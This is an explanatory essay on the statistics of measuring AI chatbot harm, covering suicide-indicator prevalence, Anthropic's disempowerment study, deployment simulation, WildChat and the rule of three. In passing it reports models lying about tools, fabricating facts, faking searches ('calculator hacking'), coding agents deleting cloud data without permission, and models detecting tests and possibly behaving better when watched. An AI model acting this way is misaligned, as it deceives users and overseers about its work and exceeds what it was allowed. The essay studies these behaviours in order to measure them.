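OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated these figures. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence, and neither did a safety update in May. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still cited the 0.15% in November. Applying that rate to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people a week, but this assumes the prevalence has stayed the same even though the users and the model have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

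### Signs of distress are not harm caused by a chatbot

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, an article in a technology newsletter, reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent". OpenAI's wording was more cautious, because its software detects *indicators* of *potential* planning or intent and sometimes gets them wrong. OpenAI explains that to catch a useful share of real cases it has to accept some false alarms. With rare conditions, even a small rate of false alarms matters a great deal:

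share flagged = true share × share of real cases detected + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose the software detects 80% of the users who show signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If it flags 0.15% of users, the true share is about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flagged users are false alarms. If it instead detects half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true share is 0.30%. OpenAI gives neither error rate and doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for them.

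Even a perfect detector of distress would count many people who were distressed before they opened ChatGPT. Some may use a chatbot because they can't get other help. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration found that nearly half of American adults who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 received no mental health treatment that year. If people found a chatbot helpful in a crisis, more people in crisis might use it, which would raise the 0.15% without harming anybody.

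Estimating harm first requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI reports that its updated model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it states that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 9% failure rate therefore doesn't show that 108,000 of 1.2 million users get a bad response each week.

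For real conversations about suicide, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, a 65% fall in responses that don't fully meet its standards. The published figures fit a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, but also one from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users each week gets one relevant response, about 42,000 of them would now get a response that falls short in the first case, and about 4,200 in the second.

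A failure by OpenAI's standards isn't necessarily a harm event either, because a poor response may have no effect on the user. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Someone who never mentions suicide to ChatGPT may still be harmed by its advice. The 0.15% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of users ChatGPT harms.

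### From one week to a year

Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week for a year, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Given only that weekly figure, the share who show such signs at least once during the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if no one shows them in more than one week.

The share of users affected over the year depends on how many weeks each affected person shows signs. Those weeks total 7.8 for every 100 users, so dividing 7.8% by the average number of weeks with signs per affected person gives that share.

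| Average number of weeks with signs, per affected person | Share of users who show signs at least once in the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 13 | 0.6% |
| 52 | 0.15% |

Applying the formula for independent queries to weeks gives 7.5%, close to the top of the range. But suicidal thoughts often last or return, so the weeks aren't independent and the true figure is probably well below 7.5%. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell how far below.

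OpenAI could settle the question by counting how many accounts show signs at least once in a year, but it would have to keep a year-long record of which users had seemed suicidal, which is very sensitive information. A less intrusive option would be to report what share of one week's affected users show signs again the next week. If half do, each later week can add at most 0.075% of users to the total, so the yearly share is at most 0.15% + 51 × 0.075%, or about 4.0%. If 80% do, it is at most 1.7%. These are upper limits because some users counted as new in a given week may have shown signs months earlier.

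The count also depends on how conversations are assigned to weeks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which builds a national estimate on the 0.15%, notes that its method may count a conversation that runs beyond a week more than once. If a long conversation about suicide counts again whenever the user returns to it, even to ask about something else, the number of weeks with signs will be too high.

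People also start and stop using ChatGPT, which changes the reference class. If the number of weekly users is steady but the average user is active in only 26 weeks of the year, twice as many people use ChatGPT during the year as in any one week. Among everyone who used it during the year, the possible range falls to between 0.075% and 3.9%, although the weekly prevalence is still 0.15%.

### Why yearly surveys are not comparable

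Surveys usually ask about suicidal thoughts over the past 12 months. SAMHSA (2026) publishes the main US figures from a 2025 survey, and The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* gives the figures for younger people from the same survey.

| Age | Serious thoughts of suicide in the past year | Made a plan | Attempted suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–17 | About 10% | 5% | 3% |
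| 18–25 | About 11% | 4% | 2% |
| All adults (18 and over) | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The 1.8% of adults who made a plan is twelve times OpenAI's 0.15%, and the 5.3% who had serious thoughts of suicide is about 35 times as high. The percentages for adults cover a year and OpenAI's covers a week, when people have far less time to have such thoughts, so neither ratio shows that ChatGPT users are less suicidal than other people.

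Dividing the yearly figure by 52 doesn't fix this, because the result, a weekly share of 0.035% for plans, is right only if everyone who made a plan was planning in just one week of the year. If they were all planning in every week, the weekly share would be 1.8%. OpenAI's 0.15% is inside this range, and would match the survey if people who made a plan were planning in an average of 4.3 weeks of the year. Depending on whether they assumed one week or 52, a reader could conclude that ChatGPT users were four times as likely as other adults to be planning suicide, or one-twelfth as likely.

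Even with matching windows, the two sources would count different things. In the survey, every respondent is asked about suicide. OpenAI counts only people who bring it up with ChatGPT, and they may be more or less open than they would be with an interviewer. The survey's "serious thoughts" category is also broader than OpenAI's category of explicit planning or intent, so the survey's figure for plans is a closer, though inexact, match.

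The populations also differ. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the survey covers American civilians aged 12 or older who don't live in institutions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that only about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the US. Age also affects the expected rate. If a service had only users aged 18 to 25, one would expect about 4% of them to make a plan in a year, more than twice the adult average, even if the service had no effect on them.

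A fair comparison would require asking ChatGPT users and similar people who don't use it the same question about the same period. It still wouldn't show whether ChatGPT caused any difference, since people who are already struggling may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

### Anthropic's rates per conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest study of this kind, counts conversations instead of users. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers tried to measure both what the chatbot does and the user's state. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

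A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, if a user asks whether their partner is being manipulative and Claude agrees without question, the user's beliefs may become less accurate, but Claude could also be right.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

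| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of 1 in 1,300 for severe cases involving beliefs covers more than delusions. The category includes conversations in which Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot and those in which it makes up information. Anthropic's example of a severe case is Claude confirming, without caveats, that a user with generic symptoms has a rare disease.

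The count of severe conversations also depends heavily on where the classifier sets the boundary between moderate and severe. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that standard counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as agreement. Moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, so if the classifier rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, these mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The first filter leads to undercounting, because it removes about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

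They also looked for evidence that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found this for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The figure for beliefs is about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Dividing it by the 0.076% with severe potential gives 63%, but this isn't the share of severe cases that lead to harm, because the researchers looked for evidence in moderate cases too.

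Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. This seems right, although false alarms could offset some of the undercount. The 95% confidence interval for beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error, not for the undercount or false alarms.

#### What the study leaves open about users

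The study examined each conversation separately and didn't track users, so it can't show how many people are at risk. Suppose the average user has five conversations a week, or 260 a year, and 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential for distorted beliefs. If each conversation independently carries that risk, about 18% of users have at least one such conversation in a year. If the same 1% of users have all of these conversations, each of them has about 20 a year.

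The evidence suggests that cases are somewhat concentrated among particular users. Anthropic describes the typical case as a person who actively and repeatedly asks Claude for guidance on personal decisions. Rates also differ greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide for someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss their marriage.

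Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This expected count is sound if Claude's rate applies to that chatbot, but they doubt that it does because models behave differently and attract different people. The 76,000 are also conversations, and the number of people could be much smaller.

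Counting by conversation also treats an exchange of 200 messages the same as a single question. Someone who discusses a worry in one long conversation may add one severe case to the count, while someone who starts a new conversation about it every day may add many, or none if each conversation looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with suicide and violence, where a request may look worrying only in light of an earlier conversation.

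For the same reasons, Anthropic's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, or 0.33%, which is more than twice OpenAI's 0.15%. But severe vulnerability includes acute crises of many kinds, and Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's is a share of weekly users.

#### Ratings from users

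Complaints would be a poor substitute for these classifiers. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often with regret.

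In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. But users choose which conversations to rate. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users would have less reason to rate ordinary conversations, and risky ones would make up a larger share of the sample even if their share of all conversations hadn't changed.

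Outside researchers can't yet fill these gaps. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. To protect privacy, the researchers could see only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. A researcher can use such percentages to repeat the calculation of 76,000 conversations a day, but not to find out how many people had them. That would take a count of the different accounts in each category, which Anthropic could release without showing anyone's messages, as long as it left out categories with very few people.

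## Which queries does a measured rate stand for?

A failure rate applies only to the kind of queries used to measure it. For example, the 9% failure rate in OpenAI's tests on self-harm and suicide applies to conversations OpenAI picked for their difficulty. Most queries that real users send to a released system are much easier, so the failure rate in production is usually far lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives both kinds of rate. GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy on about 18% of difficult prompts, but OpenAI estimated that it would do so in only 0.056% of replies in ordinary use. Over a million replies, the first rate would produce 178,000 violations and the second 560. Users should see fewer than 560, because the estimate doesn't account for safeguards outside the model.

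### What difficult prompts are for

The system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra carry the same warning about difficult prompts: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar warnings about its tests of teenagers' safety, factual errors and deception in coding.

OpenAI's name for these tests, "Production Benchmarks", could still mislead readers. The prompts come from production traffic, but OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Even a test made entirely of real queries is unrepresentative if somebody chose them for how models responded.

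One could convert the test result into an ordinary rate if one knew how common such prompts are:

overall rate = (share of difficult prompts × their failure rate) + (share of other prompts × their failure rate)

For harassment, prompts like those in the test can make up at most 0.31% of traffic, since a larger share would by itself push the violation rate above 0.056%. If they make up 0.1%, they account for about a third of the violations, and the rest come from kinds of prompts that aren't in the test.

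The conversion also differs between kinds of harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give both rates for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Prohibited content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |

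On difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content. In production, failures on sexual content were eight times as common as failures on graphic violence. The test result depends on how hard the chosen prompts are, while the production rate also depends on how often people send such requests.

Difficult prompts can even make one of two equally safe models look safer. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10 of the same 100,000 queries, with 4 failures in common. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 10 failures, the old model fails on every query and the new one fails on 40%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the GPT-6 Astra card, where older models did worse on a set of jailbreaks that attackers had designed against earlier models.

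Developers still need these tests because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests to show how a model handles them. A model that would help somebody make a nerve agent needs fixing even if hardly anybody asks it to. Difficult prompts can also reveal improvements that easier ones miss. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI explained that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard test, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of progress.

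For milder harms, the rate in ordinary use may matter more. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi doesn't much mind if a determined user can get hateful statements out of a model, as long as such statements are rare in practice.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate ordinary failure rates before releasing a model. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

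1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
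5. If OpenAI releases the model, researchers grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, a type of request that makes up 0.3% of the eligible traffic also makes up about 0.3% of the test. Nobody has to guess which requests will cause trouble.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test, and a model might behave better when it detects one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In each of six groups of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% as tests.

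### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

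#### Direction of change

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the production rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%), compared with 7 times (54%) for difficult prompts.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than it looks. Nine of the 13 cases come from the forecasts made after the fact. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concern extremism, where none of the four models failed on any test prompt, so the test couldn't detect a change in either direction. That is a weakness of difficult prompts, but without those three cases the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts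 in 16.

#### Size of the rate

The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.5 in the median case. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

However, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did no better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

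| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average score depends mostly on a few common behaviours, because the scoring rule measures how well a forecast fits the number of failures in the sample. Excluding only fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, but it rules out any claim that the simulation clearly won.

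Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, beating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, since assuming no change must be off by at least that factor in those 11. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. The better argument for the simulation is that reusing the old rate can never predict a change. The rate of lying about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

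The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A company relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from there. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so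 better engineering could make the method much more reliable.

The audit for new misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. But it was fairly common, and one case can't show how many other behaviours an audit would miss.

#### Forecasts from different reports

Improving the simulation makes old and new forecasts hard to compare. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives a forecast of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated both models on GPT-5.5's conversations, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the fall must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

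Those changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its April forecasts against GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. A forecast is much less useful as evidence if its author changes the measurement before the outcome is known. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future cards.

### The traffic that OpenAI left out

The 1.3 million conversations were a sample of only some of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out:

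- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments

They also studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer.

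These exclusions narrow the reference class. Suppose the included traffic has 10 failures per 100,000 replies, while the excluded traffic makes up 40% of all replies and has 30 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 per 100,000, so even a perfect forecast for the included traffic would understate the overall rate by almost half. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal the problem, because the check leaves out the same traffic.

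The excluded conversations could be riskier or safer than the included ones. People may open a Temporary Chat because they want to discuss something sensitive, while office workers may mostly ask for help with routine documents. The study gives no rates for either group, so its results support a claim only about consumer ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who share their data, and not about OpenAI's models in general.

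Replaying old conversations is also limited because people may use a new model differently. If a warmer model led lonely users to confide in it for hours, conversations with its predecessor would contain few examples of this. The method tests one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Some failures are also too rare to appear in the sample.

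#### Coding agents

OpenAI has separately simulated coding work using its employees' Codex tasks. This is harder because a coding agent reads and changes files, and OpenAI can't safely let an untested model do that on live systems. Another model therefore imitates the files and tools.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 such tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models were given the same tasks, the result is good evidence that Astra misbehaves less on work of this kind. But the tasks came from staff at an AI company, and OpenAI included only those whose files it could recover. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of risk to customers.

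GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it noticed the test, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

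### Which dates to sample

A model's failure rate can change while the model stays the same, because people ask for different things at different times. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for each category of misbehaviour. In the median case, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, but the largest differences were between models.

Besides user behaviour, changes to system prompts could also explain some of the variation within a deployment. OpenAI changed these standing instructions, which a model receives before each conversation, while the models were in use. Chance probably contributed too. The study's 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its weekly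 rate could easily double by chance.

The choice of comparison dates can determine whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one. Suppose an old model had 20, 25, 35 and 40 failures per 100,000 replies in four successive weeks, and its replacement has 30 in its first week. The new rate is 50% higher than the old model's first-week rate, 25% lower than its fourth-week rate, and equal to its four-week average.

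The best dates to sample conversations from depend on what the rate is for. To forecast the weeks after a release, the latest conversations are probably best. Williams and colleagues used long periods, partly to avoid depending on one season, but later concluded that recent data might have worked better. Their conversations with GPT-5.2 ran from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays. They checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from 12 to 26 March, almost six weeks after the earlier sample ended.

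A very short sample contains fewer failures to estimate a rate from and may fall in an unusual week. If the separate rates for each of the last few full weeks differ widely, a forecast based on their average needs a wide margin of error. Even the most recent month is a poor basis for a statement about a whole year, because it leaves out school holidays, exam periods and anything else that changes what people ask.

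Comparing two models is easier because a developer can replay the same conversations with both, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model can then do better just because its queries came from an easier period, although the result may still apply only to queries like those from the period when the conversations took place.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat. It contains conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

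What a rate measured on WildChat stands for depends as much on how researchers choose the conversations as on the dataset itself. For its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI took the 200 conversations in each category that its moderation software scored as most harmful, which made the test difficult. Williams and colleagues instead drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random for each of three models, so that the failure rates might resemble those in ordinary use.

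Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, errors of those sizes would put the WildChat forecast at about 4 or 24, and the forecast from recent data at about 5.7 or 17.5. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore help outsiders tell a common failure from a rare one, but it is a weak basis for ranking two similar models.

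The larger error isn't surprising, because the GPT-5.4 traffic dates from March 2026, while WildChat's conversations ended in 2024 and come from people using much weaker models. WildChat's users may also be unusual, as Hicke and Tomlinson found when comparing them with typical Copilot users.

Outside researchers also usually can't see the private reasoning that the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although that difference could be chance. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because all its conversations were with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues tested it only on OpenAI's models in chat, so an outside auditor would have to test it again before using it to estimate failure rates for Claude or for a coding agent.

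## How much testing supports a claim that a harm is rare?

A test with no harm events shows only that the harm's rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on how many independent trials the test contained, so a small test can't support a claim that a harm is very rare, even if its queries match production traffic perfectly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of harm, and sees no harm events. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can ask how high p could be before a clean result became surprising:

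1. Call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest p that avoids this satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%.

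The 95% means that if the rate were above 3/n, a clean test of this size would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. The limit is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 0.7/n at 50%.

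If the test finds harm events, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. The last column applies this reasoning to the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Harm events in the test | 95% upper limit | Limit after 1,000 trials | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.3% | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.5% | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.6% | 578 million |
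| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.8% | 711 million |

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing the same for them would take much less driving, at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

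Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is at least as safe as human drivers would take at least 275 million miles, and that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, so even this safer fleet would probably fail the test.

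Proving a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if automated cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles.

Driverless Future, a website about automated cars, objects that RAND should have used fatal crashes per mile instead of deaths per mile. One crash can kill several people, and how many it kills depends partly on things other than the driver. The objection is sound, since two deaths in the same car aren't independent events. But counting crashes would only raise the target from 275 million miles to about 300 million, because there are about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes.

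RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the safety of automated cars accurately until very many were on the road. This is roughly what happened with Waymo, which built up its 271.3 million driverless miles by running a taxi service. At over 4 million miles a week, it passed 275 million in early July 2026 and would have reached about 360 million by early December.

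Those miles did include a death, however. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Counting one death raises the target from 275 million miles to 435 million.

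The target falls again if one counts vehicles for both the human drivers and the fleet, as Waymo does for injuries. Suppose that human drivers' cars are in fatal crashes at a rate of 1.68 per 100 million miles, the rate used earlier to compare cars with large trucks. To show a lower rate, a fleet with one car in a fatal crash needs about 282 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 375 million. Waymo has probably passed the first figure, but it puts serious injuries and deaths in a single category, so its published totals don't show how many fatal crashes its cars have been in. The benchmark also covers roads of every kind across the US, while Waymo drives mainly on city streets.

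Outsiders can't do this calculation for most other operators because they don't have the mileage data, and IIHS notes that no national rule requires operators to publish it.

### What 1,000 clean queries show

If a chatbot answers 1,000 test queries without a harm event, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.3% of queries. The invented chatbot with 100 million users receives a billion queries a day, so a rate at that limit would mean 3 million harm events a day.

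| Clean test queries | 95% upper limit | Harm events a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The chatbot's assumed rate was one harm event per million queries, which came to 1,000 events a day. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of finding none. The developer would need 3 million queries without a harm event to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

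Stricter targets quickly become impractical to test. Keeping each user's yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 requires a harm rate of at most one in 36.5 million queries, which would take about 110 million clean queries to demonstrate. Showing that the chance of any harm in a deployment-year is at most 1% would take about 110 trillion clean queries, or 300 years of the chatbot's traffic, so no developer can establish that claim by counting clean answers alone.

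The rule also assumes that the grader notices every harm event. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated grader with a person's judgement of 200 answers. The grader caught 76% of the answers that the person considered failures. If a grader catches harm events at that rate, 1,000 queries with no detected harm provide only as much evidence as about 760 perfectly graded ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.39%.

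A developer can also spoil a test by reusing it. Suppose a model fails on two of 1,000 queries, the developer trains it until it passes both, and a second run on the same queries has no failures. The rule of three doesn't apply to the second run, because the developer fitted the model to those queries. To claim an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, the developer would need to run 1,000 new queries without a failure.

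### Why repeating a prompt is not a new trial

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. A tester could get 1,000 answers by sending 1,000 prompts once each or ten prompts 100 times each, but the two tests would support very different claims.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would almost certainly find some of the bad ones. A test with ten prompts would miss them 90% of the time, however often the tester repeated each prompt. A tester who ran each of the ten prompts 100 times, found no harm and counted the runs as 1,000 independent trials would put the rate below 0.3%, when it is really 1%. The test contains only ten independent trials, which give an upper limit of 26%.

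If every prompt instead carried the same risk, the repeats would be as good as new prompts. Most real tests are somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for such cases:

effective number of trials ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten prompts, 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 92 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 3.3%.

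Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 safety-related prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen, 5 answers per prompt | Qwen, 150 answers per prompt | Gemma, 5 answers per prompt | Gemma, 150 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
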